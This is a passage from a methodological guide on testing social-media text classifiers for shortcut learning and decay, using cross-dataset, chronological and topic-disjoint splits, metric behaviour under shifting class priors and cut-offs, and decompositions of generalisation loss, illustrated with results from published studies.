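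The datasets held out in turn must also be separate in substance. Fomin merged two of them because they used identical instructions to the model, and checked the rest for near-duplicates. For social media data, the equivalent would be to hold out together any datasets that share authors, search terms or a collection script. To test a classifier on new platforms, the builder should hold out all the datasets from one platform at once. Otherwise the classifier can learn patterns specific to Reddit from one Reddit dataset and use them on another.

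### Can a classifier name the source?

A quicker check, which needs no label mapping, is to train a simple classifier to name the dataset each post came from and score it on held-out posts. Torralba and Efros did this with images. Fomin's version named the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time with one set of features and 89.1% with another. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

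High accuracy in this test means that the posts contain cues to their source that a classifier could use. Knowing the source helps to predict abuse only if the share of abusive posts differs between datasets. The result is therefore best reported with a table of classes by source. It is most worrying when most datasets contain mainly one class, as in Fomin's pool.

Testing whether a classifier can identify which dataset a post came from exaggerates the other differences between datasets if some contain only abusive posts and others only harmless ones. With two abusive and two harmless datasets of equal size, a classifier that can only detect abuse will name the right dataset half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. Running the test within one class avoids this problem. If a classifier can still tell the harmless posts of one dataset from those of another, it must be using something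 other than the label, such as the platform, period or topic, and the words with the largest weights will often show which.

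## Testing on later posts and on unseen topics

A cross-dataset test needs a second dataset with comparable labels, which many tasks don't have. If the posts have dates or recorded topics, the builder can still make the test harder by splitting the one dataset differently. In a chronological split, the classifier trains on earlier posts and is tested on later ones. In a topic-disjoint split, no topic or event appears in both the training and test data. Because the platform and usually the labelling rules stay the same, a drop in the score has fewer possible explanations than a drop between two separate datasets.

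### How a random split leaks events

People post about an event in bursts, and a random split spreads each burst across the training and test data. If a dataset has m posts about an event, and each has an 80% chance of going into the training data, then a test post about that event has a 1 − 0.2^(m − 1) chance of having at least one other post about it in the training data. That is 80% for an event with two posts, 96% with three and 99.8% with five. Posts that repeat the same rumour also usually share a label, so a classifier can label the test posts by recognising the rumour, without learning how rumours differ from other news.

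Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, measured the effect on the four most popular benchmarks for rumour detection, where the task was to tell rumours from non-rumours. They list 20 papers from 2020 to 2022 that used random splits of these datasets. Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 are small collections of tweets. PHEME contains tweets about nine breaking news events, such as the Ottawa shooting, and the fourth dataset comes from the Chinese platform Weibo.

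For the chronological split, Mu and colleagues sorted the posts by date, trained on the earliest 70%, used the next 10% as a development set (for choosing settings) and tested on the latest 20%. This was impossible for Twitter 16 and Weibo, where rumours and non-rumours come from periods that don't overlap, so the latest 20% of posts would all belong to one class. For these two datasets, they sorted each class separately and tested on the latest 20% of each, which they call a stratified chronological split. This test is easier because a word that dates a post can still reveal its class.

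These are the macro F1 scores of a logistic regression on words and short phrases, and of fine-tuned BERT:

| Dataset | Posts used | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, chronological | BERT, random | BERT, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 742 | 85.0 | 56.4 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 410 | 89.3 | 48.7 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 80.9 | 63.9 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
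| Weibo | 4,664 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

On the two small datasets, the classifiers learned almost nothing that helped with later posts. Half the test posts in Twitter 16 are rumours, so BERT's score of 47.2 is no better than guessing. On the later posts of Twitter 15, BERT labelled 85 of 148 correctly, while labelling every post a non-rumour would have got 96 right.

To see how much text the two parts shared, Mu and colleagues counted the test posts that were near copies of a training post. They allowed a difference of up to 20 characters, or about two or three words. In Twitter 15, for example, a tweet mourning the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker appeared in six versions in the training data and four in the test data, and BERT labelled all four correctly. Their counts also give BERT's accuracy on the near copies and on the other posts:

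| Dataset | Near copies, random split | Near copies, chronological split | Accuracy on near copies, random | Accuracy on other posts, random | Accuracy on all posts, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 35 of 149 | 3 of 148 | 100% | 89% | 57% |
| Twitter 16 | 26 of 83 | 6 of 82 | 96% | 93% | 59% |
| PHEME | 181 of 1,161 | 39 of 1,161 | 92% | 86% | 74% |
| Weibo | 129 of 933 | 41 of 933 | 97% | 92% | 89% |

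Near copies are common in the random splits, but they explain little of the difference in accuracy. Without them, BERT's accuracy on the random split of Twitter 15 would fall only from 92% to 89%, still 32 points above its accuracy on later posts. Many of the remaining test posts probably describe the same events as training posts in different words. Deleting duplicates but keeping the random split therefore fixes only a small part of the problem.

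Even the chronological scores may be too high. Mu and colleagues point out that BERT was trained after the four benchmarks came out, so its training text may have covered the later events.

### Building a chronological split

The builder should sort posts by when they were written, not when they were collected or labelled. After choosing the cut-off dates, the builder should check the share of posts in each class in each part. In PHEME's chronological split, rumours make up 35% of the training posts, 12% of the development posts and 41% of the test posts. Anyone who tunes a decision threshold on that development set will tune it for a far lower share of rumours than the test set contains. Leaving out a few days or weeks of posts on either side of each cut-off also helps, because a burst of posts about one event may otherwise fall on both sides.

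The score on later posts isn't quite comparable with the score on a random split, because the test posts differ. The later posts might be harder for any classifier, even one trained on posts from the same weeks. To control for this, the builder trains two classifiers on the same number of posts and tests both on the same later posts. One is trained only on earlier posts, and the other on posts from the whole period, excluding the test posts. The difference between their scores is the drop caused by training on older posts.

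Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, used this design on three collections of tweets about disasters. They divided the time covered by each dataset into two equal periods and tested BERT on a random half of the tweets from the second. They trained one version on all the tweets from the first period and a control on half the tweets from each. The largest single dataset contains about 22,000 tweets from 17 days around Hurricane Sandy in 2012, labelled as relevant to the storm or not. The control reached an F1 of 87.7 on this dataset and the version trained on earlier tweets reached 81.2, a loss of 6.5 points within little more than a week. The average losses in the other two collections, which cover 26 and 19 disasters, were 4.4 and 4.1 points.

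Those two losses may be smaller partly because the tweets were collected by keyword search, so the same terms appear in both periods. The Sandy dataset instead includes everything posted by people identified as being in the storm's path, so its language could change more over time. But the collections also differ in size and in their classes, so this is only one possible reason.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, ran a similar test over months on about 256,000 comments from the website of a large German newspaper. The moderators had rejected 6.6% of them, and the task was to predict which. One classifier trained on comments from the year up to November 2019, and the control on equally many from the whole period to June 2020. On comments from the last eight months, the control had an F1 of 0.632 and the other classifier 0.590. The difference grew sharply in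 March 2020, when COVID-19 took over the news:

| Month of the test comments | Trained on the whole period | Trained on earlier comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The classifier's score fell by 0.182 in seven months, but the control's fell by 0.121 over the same months, so ageing training data probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The June comments were probably also harder, or included a different share of rejected ones. Ageing may have lowered the control's score too, since only a third of its training comments came from the test months.

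Some losses are much larger. Justen and colleagues cite an earlier study of hate speech in Italian tweets, in which BERT's F1 score fell by 0.227 in six months and a simpler classifier's fell by 0.284.

### Rolling tests with growing gaps

A single cut-off gives a single number, which depends on what happened to be in the news on either side of it. A rolling test repeats the experiment at many dates. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, trained a classifier on each year of a dataset and tested it on every year, including earlier ones. If i is the training year and j the test year, the temporal gap is G = j − i. For a dataset covering N years, they averaged the macro F1 scores F(i, j) over all pairs with the same gap:

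P(G) = [sum of F(i, i + G) over all possible i] / (N − |G|).

P(0) is the score on held-out posts from the training year, so the drop from P(0) to P(3), for example, measures the effect of a three-year gap. Every year had the same number of texts and the same class prior, so differences in these could not have caused the drop.

They applied this to three datasets. Scores fell most on tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, which were labelled "support" or "oppose" based on their hashtags. BERT, the best model on these tweets, lost more than 10% when the test tweets were five years newer than the training tweets and more than 15% when they were five years older. Scores fell only slightly on tweets from 2013 to 2020 that were labelled positive or negative based on their emojis. On Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018, where the classifier had to tell one-star from five-star reviews,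 scores on later years stayed level or rose.

Scores for the longest gaps are the least reliable because they come from the fewest pairs of years. Six years of tweets contain six pairs with a gap of zero but only one with a gap of +5, training on 2014 and testing on 2019. If 2019 was an unusually hard year, the drop in P(5) will look like decay. It is therefore better to report the whole table of training years against test years and compare scores within one test year, just as it is safer to compare scores down a column of a cross-dataset table than across a row.

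Pramanick and colleagues condense such a table into one number, which they call temporal rigidity. For each pair of different periods i and j, they take the absolute difference between the classifier's score on j and its score on its own period i, divide it by |i − j|, and average the results. Because the differences are absolute, an improvement on later posts raises the number as much as an equal loss does, so readers still need the table to tell the two apart.

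When labels for later years don't exist yet, vocabulary can be used to predict roughly how well a classifier will perform on texts from those years. Alkhalifa and colleagues divide the number of words that appear in both periods by the number that appear only in the test period. If 8,000 of 10,000 test words also occur in the training texts, this familiarity score is 8,000/2,000 = 4. It correlated with macro F1 at 0.49 to 0.58 in the three datasets, so it can warn of a loss in performance but is too imprecise to estimate its size. The book reviews had few new words from year to year, and their vocabulary shrank over time, which may be why older classifiers still performed so well on them.

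Tweets can drift within days even without a disaster. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared ways of splitting data on seven language tasks, including predicting the emoji in a tweet. Because the test sets differed, they measured the share of a guessing baseline's errors that a model removes, (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the model's score and b is the baseline's. On the emoji task, this share was 12.5% with a random split and 9.1% on tweets from the day after the training data ended. They also trained on one day at a time and tested on the last day of a 62-day span, and found that the score correlated significantly with the gap between the two days.

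Søgaard and colleagues also tried to imitate new data by choosing test texts that differed as much as possible from the training texts. In four of the seven tasks, the score on this split was still higher than on new samples. Real later posts are therefore a better test than an artificially difficult split of old ones.

It is less clear whether a random split still picks the best model. Alkhalifa and colleagues found that the model with the highest score in the year of its training data usually stayed ahead in other years, because all the models declined in much the same way. Søgaard and colleagues found a counterexample in a program that labels words by part of speech. When one of its layers was removed, its error reduction fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on articles from another news source. Models are most likely to change rank when they differ in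 how much they use a shortcut.

A platform that keeps collecting labels needs to know how well this month's classifier will do next month. In a walk-forward test, the builder trains on a fixed number of recent months, tests on the next one, then moves both windows forward. In an expanding-window test, the builder trains on all the earlier months, so the training set grows each round. Later rounds then have more training posts as well as different news, so a change in score could come from either. Pramanick and colleagues got an average F1 of only 68.7 on the Sandy tweets with an expanding window over ten periods, because the early rounds had very little training data.

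Matos, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts*, ran both versions on transcripts of videos of Jair Bolsonaro from his four years as president of Brazil. Fact-checkers had identified false claims in 2,355 segments, and about 337,000 segments had none. They trained two transformers pretrained on Portuguese text, BERTimbau and PTT5, on at least six months of segments and tested them on the following month. Macro F1 ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the month. Because false claims were so rare, labeling every segment as free of false claims would score about 0.5, and in the worst months the classifiers were hardly better than that.

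Scores fell in the second half of 2022, around the presidential election, even for the version trained on all earlier months. Old data apparently didn't prepare the classifiers for the campaign. Monthly scores are noisy, though, because an average month has only about 50 false segments. Although the study is recent, both of its transformers date from 2020, so it doesn't show how a current language model would have done.

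### Three causes of decay

These falls reflect more than shortcuts, because a genuine sign of abuse can fall out of use just as a forum's running joke can. It helps to separate the causes by what changed between the two periods: the subjects people write about, what their words mean, or the label a given text receives. If x is a text and y its label, a change in subjects is a change in p(x), the mix of texts, and a change in labels for the same text is a change in p(y | x).

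New subjects are the easiest to detect. Justen and colleagues list the words that first appeared in their test months, including "corona", which occurred 3,019 times in the comments of March and April 2020, and the German words for "mask requirement" and "panic buying". A bag-of-words classifier from 2019 has no weight for any of them. A shortcut based on an old event also stops working when the subject changes, because people no longer mention the event. The classifier then has to rely on whatever else it learned, which was very little in the case of Twitter 15.

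Justen and colleagues also cut their data into five periods of four months, trained classifiers on each and tested them on all the others. The classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later comments but little or nothing on earlier ones. Their explanation is that later comments still mention older news stories, while earlier comments can't mention later ones. On the gender equality tweets, losses were larger on earlier posts, so this isn't a general rule.

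Words that change meaning are harder to notice, because the classifier already has a weight for them. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, studied this in depression detection. Before the pandemic, people with depression used "panic", "isolated", "cuts" and "strain" more than others did. In 2020 these words mostly referred to panic buying, quarantine, economic cuts and strains of the virus. A classifier trained on older posts would count these uses as signs of depression.

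To find unstable words, they compared each word's neighbours in two periods. They trained word embeddings on each period separately. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The stability of a word w between periods P and Q is

S(w; P, Q) = |N_P(w) ∩ N_Q(w)| / k,

where N_P(w) is the set of the k words nearest to w in period P. If 30 of a word's 100 nearest neighbours are the same in both periods, its stability is 0.3. The calculation needs no labels, so a builder can run it on new posts as soon as they arrive.

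Some of Harrigian and Dredze's results separate the effect of words that fell out of use from that of words whose meaning changed. They trained a classifier on tweets from 2012–2013 and tested it on tweets from 2015–2016. F1 was 0.699 with every frequent word from the training period, 0.775 with only the words that were also frequent in the test period, and 0.783 with only the most stable of those. Most of the gain therefore came from removing words that had gone out of use. In a smaller Twitter dataset the three scores were 0.656, 0.677 and 0.715, so unstable words did more damage there. The last score in each series is probably a little too high because it is the best result from several vocabulary sizes.

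This problem may not show up in a test score. Harrigian and Dredze trained classifiers that used more or fewer of the unstable words. The classifiers had almost the same F1 on held-out users from the original datasets. Harrigian and Dredze then applied them to tens of thousands of people on Twitter and Reddit to estimate how the share with signs of depression changed between spring 2019 and spring 2020. For one training dataset, the estimates differed by nearly 10 percentage points depending on the vocabulary. In some cases, one classifier showed a rise and another showed a fall. Anyone who uses a classifier to follow a trend needs to check it on data from the new period, because a few words can produce an apparent trend.

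The correct label for a comment can change even when the language doesn't. If a newspaper's managers decide to tolerate less, moderators will reject comments in 2020 that they would have published in 2019, and a classifier that learned the old standard perfectly will misclassify them. Justen and colleagues call this real concept drift, as opposed to virtual drift, where only the mix of texts changes. They think virtual drift is more likely in comment moderation. The direct test for real drift is to mix old and new comments, hide the dates and have today's moderators label them all. If they often disagree with the old labels, the standard has changed.

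Whether a change belongs to the second or third cause depends on how much context the classifier can use. For a model that only counts words, "isolated" used to predict depression and now doesn't, so p(y | x) has changed. For a reader of the whole sentence, "I feel isolated from everyone" means what it always did, and sentences about quarantine have become more common. A transformer could in principle tell these uses of "isolated" apart, but Harrigian and Dredze cite evidence that such models don't do so reliably without further training on newer text.

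### Splitting by topic or event

A topic-disjoint split assigns whole topics to either the training or the test data, so each post needs a topic label. Some datasets include these labels. For others, researchers can derive them from search terms, hashtags or a topic model. A post about two topics on different sides of the split has to be removed. With few topics, researchers can leave out each in turn, as with datasets in the previous section. With hundreds, it is more practical to sort the topics into five or ten groups and leave out one group at a time. Each group should contain both classes, or macro F1 will mean little.

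PHEME is one of the few rumour datasets that record which event each rumour is about. Mu and colleagues trained on eight of its nine events and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each event. BERT's macro F1 was 70.7 on the held-out events, compared with 84.8 on a random split and 73.7 on a chronological one. Logistic regression scored 63.2 on the held-out events, 80.9 on the random split and 63.9 on the chronological one. Scores on the held-out events and the chronological split were similar, probably because breaking news events happen one after another, so splitting PHEME by date nearly splits it by event. BERT's three-point difference between these two tests is weak evidence that one is harder, because the average over the nine events varied a good deal between runs.

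When a test leaves out one shooting, the classifier may still train on posts about a later one, which a system in real use could not have seen. *A longitudinal study of topic classification on Twitter* (2022) combines this kind of split with a split by time. The study collected over 800 million tweets from 2013 and 2014 and trained classifiers to find tweets on ten broad themes, such as natural disasters and celebrity deaths, using hashtags as labels.

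A classifier could do well on this task by memorising the hashtags. The study therefore sorted each theme's hashtags by the date of their first use and gave the earliest to the training data, the next to the development data and the newest to the test data. It also split the tweets by date and removed any tweet with a training hashtag from the development and test data. For example, if #ripmandela was in the training data, the classifier had to recognise tweets about a later death without that tag. Mean average precision, which is high when the relevant tweets come near the top of a ranked list, fell by about 35% between day 50 and day 350 after training.

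When the development data contained the training hashtags, the settings that looked best were those that helped a classifier memorise them. Removing those hashtags from the development data improved mean average precision on the test tweets by about 11%, with the same training data. A builder who holds out topics for the test should also hold out a separate set of topics for choosing settings.

A classifier can succeed on an unseen topic without having learned the task, because the new topic may resemble the old ones. *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining* (2021) examined models built specifically to carry over from one topic to another in argument mining, the task of finding the arguments people make about a question. The study approximated the models' decisions with linear models to see which words mattered, wrote difficult examples and removed parts of the vocabulary. It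 found that the models still relied mostly on spurious correlations and generalised only to closely related topics.

The most informative comparison was with a model given only function words and a few other common words. On topics far from the training topics, it beat a leading cross-topic model that had the full text. What the leading model had learned from the remaining words therefore hurt its performance there, on balance. Function words are still not a reliable sign of an argument, since they too can reflect the style of one source. But the comparison is easy to repeat. If a model with almost no information about a post's topic does as well on distant topics as the full classifier, the full classifier has gained nothing there from the content words.

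Researchers are still discussing how far the finding extends. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) describes the idea that BERT relies on shortcuts within topics as speculation, and sets out to test leading models across the existing benchmarks. In the meantime, it makes sense to include some test topics that are far from the training topics and to publish the score for each topic. Knife crime, for example, is an easy test for a classifier trained on gun control because the two topics are similar.

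### When a chronological split reveals nothing

A chronological split can expose a classifier's reliance on a cue only if the link between the cue and the class changes over time. In the notation used for random splits, the builder replaces P_D(s | y) for the earlier posts with the same distribution for the later ones. If the builder collected both sets of posts in the same way, the two distributions may be equal. In the four-feature example above, the platform cue would then still match the class in 95% of the later posts, and the classifier that depends on it would still score 96.8%.

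One of the Reddit datasets that Harrigian and Dredze used labels people as depressed if they have started a thread in r/depression. A classifier trained on data from 2016–2017 had an F1 of 0.659 one year later and 0.670 both two and three years later. On a second Reddit dataset, which used self-reported diagnoses as labels, F1 stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 for up to four years. These steady scores are equally consistent with classifiers that detect depression and with classifiers that detect the lasting habits of people who post in that forum or announce a diagnosis.

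A score may also stay level without a shortcut. People praised and criticised books in much the same words in 2018 as in 2005, so nothing about the Amazon reviews suggests a shortcut. The builder can't distinguish this case from the Reddit one by the score alone, but can examine how the posts were labelled and whether that procedure took the classes from different sources in both periods.

The Weibo dataset fails that examination because its rumours are posts identified by the platform's debunking service, while its non-rumours come from Chinese media. If news organisations have a recognisable house style, a classifier can use it in any year. This might explain why BERT lost less than four points on later Weibo posts but over 30 on Twitter 15. Mu and colleagues suggest instead that time matters more in small datasets, and their results don't show which explanation is right. Testing the classifier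 on non-rumour posts from ordinary users, which lack the house style, would help to settle this.

Splitting by topic can catch a cue that splitting by date misses. If the sarcastic posts in a dataset are mostly about politics in every year, the word "senator" predicts sarcasm in the later posts too, but it doesn't help with posts about a topic missing from the training data. Neither split helps when each class comes from its own forum. If all the posts in one class come from r/Anxiety, the later posts and the posts on new topics do too, so the builder again needs posts from the combinations of class and source that the dataset lacks.

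## Working out why the score fell

A classifier's score can fall on new data even if the classifier didn't rely on a shortcut. The new dataset may contain fewer abusive posts, its labels may mean something different, or its posts may be harder for any classifier. It makes sense to start with the explanations that take only arithmetic to test, since the others need new labels or another round of training.

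### A different class prior

Take a classifier that catches 90% of abusive posts (recall r = 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (false-positive rate f = 0.05). If a share π of all posts is abusive, the classifier correctly flags rπ of all posts and wrongly flags f(1 − π). Its precision is therefore

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive posts and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones. When half the posts are positive, its precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025) = 0.95. When only 5% are positive, its precision is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0475) = 0.49. F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.63, although the classifier's error rate on each class is unchanged.

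| Share of abusive posts | Precision | F1 | Macro F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.7% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Average precision scores a ranking of posts from most to least suspicious. It is the sum of the precision at each step down the ranking, weighted by the recall gained at that step. This classifier's ranking has only two steps, the posts it flags and the rest, so at a prior of 5% its average precision is 0.90 × 0.49 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.44. A random ranking would score about 0.05, the class prior.

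Balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925 in every row, and ROC-AUC doesn't change either, because both are calculated from rates within each class. They stay constant only while the mix of posts within each class stays the same. If the new harmless posts include more angry ones, f rises and both measures fall.

To test this explanation, compare recall and the false-positive rate on the two datasets. If both are about the same, the prior accounts for the fall. It is also possible to recalculate F1 at a common prior π₀, as *Master your Metrics with Calibration* does in a method from 2019 and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does with this formula:

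F1 at π₀ = 2r / [2r + f(1 − π₀)/π₀ + (1 − r)].

Opitz describes a similar correction that scales every class to the same size before calculating the score.

The prior matters a great deal in *HateDay*, a study of hate speech by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024). They labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022 and tested models publicly available in August 2024. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck (a set of test sentences, most of them hateful), 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets, of which only 0.7% were hateful. The invented classifier's score falls by about as much between the first and last rows of the table, even though the classifier itself gets no worse.

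But the prior explains only part of the difference in scores. The best model for Nigerian tweets had a higher average precision than the best model for German tweets (30.9% against 19.3%), even though a smaller share of the Nigerian tweets were hateful (0.3% against 1.0%). Tonneau and colleagues also found that the models confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones. On average, offensive tweets made up 32% of the 50 tweets in a sample that the models ranked as most likely to be hateful. Reporting ROC-AUC, or average precision at a common prior, would help to separate the effect of the prior from the effect of this confusion.

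### A badly placed cut-off

Suppose every post on a new platform gets half the probability it would have got on the old one. The order of the posts is the same, so the classifier still separates abuse from harmless posts equally well, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it flags nothing. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates with constructed examples that ROC-AUC and average precision depend only on the ranking, so neither would change here. The four measures therefore respond differently:

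| Measure | Changes with the class prior | Changes with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| F1 and macro F1 | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | No | Yes |
| Average precision | Yes | No |
| ROC-AUC | No | No |

If balanced accuracy falls while ROC-AUC holds, the cut-off is probably the cause. To check this directly, researchers can choose a new cut-off using a few hundred labelled posts from the new dataset, then score the classifier on the remaining labelled posts.

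A change in the prior can also make a previously good cut-off unsuitable. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate on the old data, Bayes' rule corrects them by multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. Going from a prior of 50% to one of 5% divides the odds by 19. A post with an old probability of 0.5 now has a probability of 0.05, and only posts that used to score above 0.95 are more likely abusive than not.

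When ROC-AUC falls by more than chance would explain, the classifier is ranking posts less well by the new labels, so the posts or the labels must have changed. A change in the class prior or a poorly placed cut-off is not enough to explain the fall.

### A different label definition

Google's Perspective API defines toxicity as covering rude comments that may make people leave a discussion, so an insult aimed at one bad driver counts as toxic. The same insult isn't hate speech in Davidson's dataset, where the hatred has to be directed at a group or its members. The Waseem and Hovy guidelines count even support for certain hashtags as hate speech. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* treats "offensive" as the broadest of these terms and "abusive" as implying intent, and it places hate speech under both.

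Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the classes in six datasets. They gave matching classes the same name, averaged the word embeddings of the posts in each class and measured the distances between the averages. "Hate speech" in Davidson's dataset was close to "identity hate" in a set of Wikipedia comments but far from "hate speech" in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. "Sexism" in that corpus was closer to general toxicity on Wikipedia than to "misogyny" in another Twitter dataset. An average of word embeddings also reflects the posts' topics and platform, so these distances don't measure differences in definition alone.

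They then ran Perspective's toxicity classifier on each class, together with the harmless posts from the same dataset, and found that F1 varied widely between classes with the same name. The class prior also complicates this result. In Davidson's dataset, 83% of tweets are hateful or offensive, so a program that labels every post toxic has an F1 of 0.91. On the Wikipedia comments, at most 10% of which are toxic, the same program has an F1 of at most 0.18. Perspective's higher F1 for toxicity on Davidson's tweets is therefore unsurprising.

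The share of hateful posts in a test set can't fully explain the differences in F1 for hate speech. Perspective had a higher F1 for hate speech on Davidson than on Hateval, a dataset about women and immigrants. Yet hateful tweets made up only about 26% of the Davidson test set and 42% of the Hateval one, which should have favoured Hateval.

The same three researchers trained classifiers on nine datasets in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?* (2021). Classifiers trained to detect "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" posts generalized better to other datasets than those trained to detect "hate speech", plausibly because the broader classes include much of the narrower one. Toxic training examples include both slurs and ordinary insults, whereas a classifier trained on hate speech may have learned to label ordinary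 insults as harmless. Besides the class definitions, the share of unfamiliar words in the new dataset affected performance.

A classifier may not learn the definition in its dataset's guidelines, so reading them isn't enough to rule out a mismatch. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) broke the definitions of six datasets into parts, such as whether an attack on men or white people counts, and tested classifiers on an extended version of HateCheck. One dataset's definition explicitly includes attacks on such dominant groups, but the classifiers trained on that dataset missed many of them.

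A better check is to relabel a few hundred of the new posts by the old dataset's rules, as when setting up a cross-dataset test, and score the classifier against both sets of labels. If its accuracy is 0.70 against the new labels and 0.85 against the labels made by the old rules, the change of definition accounts for 15 points of the loss on those posts. Any loss that remains under the old rules needs another explanation. The change of definition will often not be the only cause. *xList-Hate* (2026) lists both varying definitions and dataset-specific shortcuts among the reasons hate speech classifiers transfer poorly.

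### A harder or noisier test set

The in-dataset score is a poor baseline if the new posts are harder for any classifier. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three datasets. A classifier trained on dataset A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A classifier trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C. The first classifier is therefore 5 points worse than the second on B and 5 points better than the third on C, although its score fell by 15 points both times.

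The classifier trained on the new dataset is a reference model. It makes it possible to split the generalisation gap (the in-dataset score minus the score on the new data) into two parts:

S − X = (T − X) + (S − T),

where S is the in-dataset score, X is the same classifier's score on the new data, and T is the reference model's score there. The first part is what the classifier loses by having been trained elsewhere. The second is the difference in difficulty. For the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus and tested on Kumar's comments, the 25.3-point gap consists of 15.2 and 10.1 points.

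Calderon and colleagues measured both parts in over 14,000 combinations of model, training data and test data. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the generalisation gap in five of seven tasks. Some of this is true by definition, since the gap includes the difference in difficulty. They also found many cases of the reverse problem, in which a classifier's score rises on an easier dataset but a reference model would do better, so a score that doesn't fall can hide a failure.

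Even a reference model of the same kind, trained on the same number of posts, can give a misleading comparison because it can learn shortcuts in the new dataset. Using them raises T and makes the original classifier look worse than it is. A reference score near 1.0 on a task that people find difficult is a reason to inspect the new dataset before attributing the lower score to the original classifier.

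Wrong labels lower the score too. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes, a classifier with a true accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a two-class classifier is right on 95% of posts but 10% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes, its measured accuracy will be about 86%. *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language* (Seemann, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports contradictory labels in samples from nine English and German datasets, along with posts that nobody could judge without the missing context. To see whether such errors matter, the builder can have several annotators relabel a sample, then score both the classifier and the reference model on the posts where the annotators agree.

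Annotators can agree on most of a dataset and still disagree often about a rare class. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets in *HateDay*. The remaining 6.6% is over nine times the share of hateful tweets, so the labels of the hateful class could be much less certain than those of the dataset as a whole.

### Dividing the loss by formula

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide the loss without training a reference model. Let P be the old data, Q the new data and S a set of texts common in both. R_P(x) is the classifier's average error on texts like x under the old labels, and R_Q(x) is the same under the new ones. The increase in error is then

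(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first bracket is large if the new data contains more of the posts that were already difficult to classify, the middle one if similar posts now have different labels, and the last if the classifier does badly on unfamiliar posts. To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old posts from new ones and give the most weight to posts it can't clearly identify as either.

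This works poorly if the datasets barely overlap, as in Fomin's pool of prompts, where a classifier could almost always identify the source. The formula also does not distinguish a lost cue from a changed definition. In the four-feature example, once the platform cue loses its value, posts with the same four features have a different chance of being abusive. The loss would therefore appear in the middle term, as it would if the annotators had changed their rules.

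*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features whose weights have to change to recover the lost performance. If that set consists of a forum's name and its usual sign-offs, the builder has specific cues to test.

### A macro F1 of 0.005

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failed transfer. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, on Ax-to-Grind, a collection of about 10,000 Urdu news articles labelled real or fake. The model had a macro F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. On a second collection, Notri-Fact, the model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although only 6,711 were. Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 on this collection.

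That number can't be right. Haroon gives the accuracy as 0.501, and on balanced data a classifier with an accuracy of 0.5 has a macro F1 of at least 0.33. A program that calls every article fake gets this minimum, with an F1 of about 0.67 for the fake class and 0 for the real class. The reported figure matches the F1 of the real class alone. If 17 of the 38 articles that the model called real were real, that F1 is 2 × 17/(38 + 6,677) = 0.005, and the macro F1 is 0.34.

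An English result in the same paper has the same problem, with a macro F1 of 0.006 at an accuracy of 0.500. The paper also reports a score of 0.004 from repeated runs of one sarcasm experiment, but it reports that a technical error prevented the experiment from being completed, so that score is best ignored.

The failure on Notri-Fact is still real, since a classifier that calls 99.7% of articles fake is useless. Both collections are balanced, so a difference in class prior can't explain it. A model trained on Notri-Fact scored 0.954 there, so the articles aren't especially hard to classify, unless that model used a shortcut of its own. The cut-off could still be the cause, because the failing classifier might have ranked the articles fairly well but given nearly all of them a probability of being fake above 0.5. The paper doesn't report ROC-AUC, which would show how well it ranked them.

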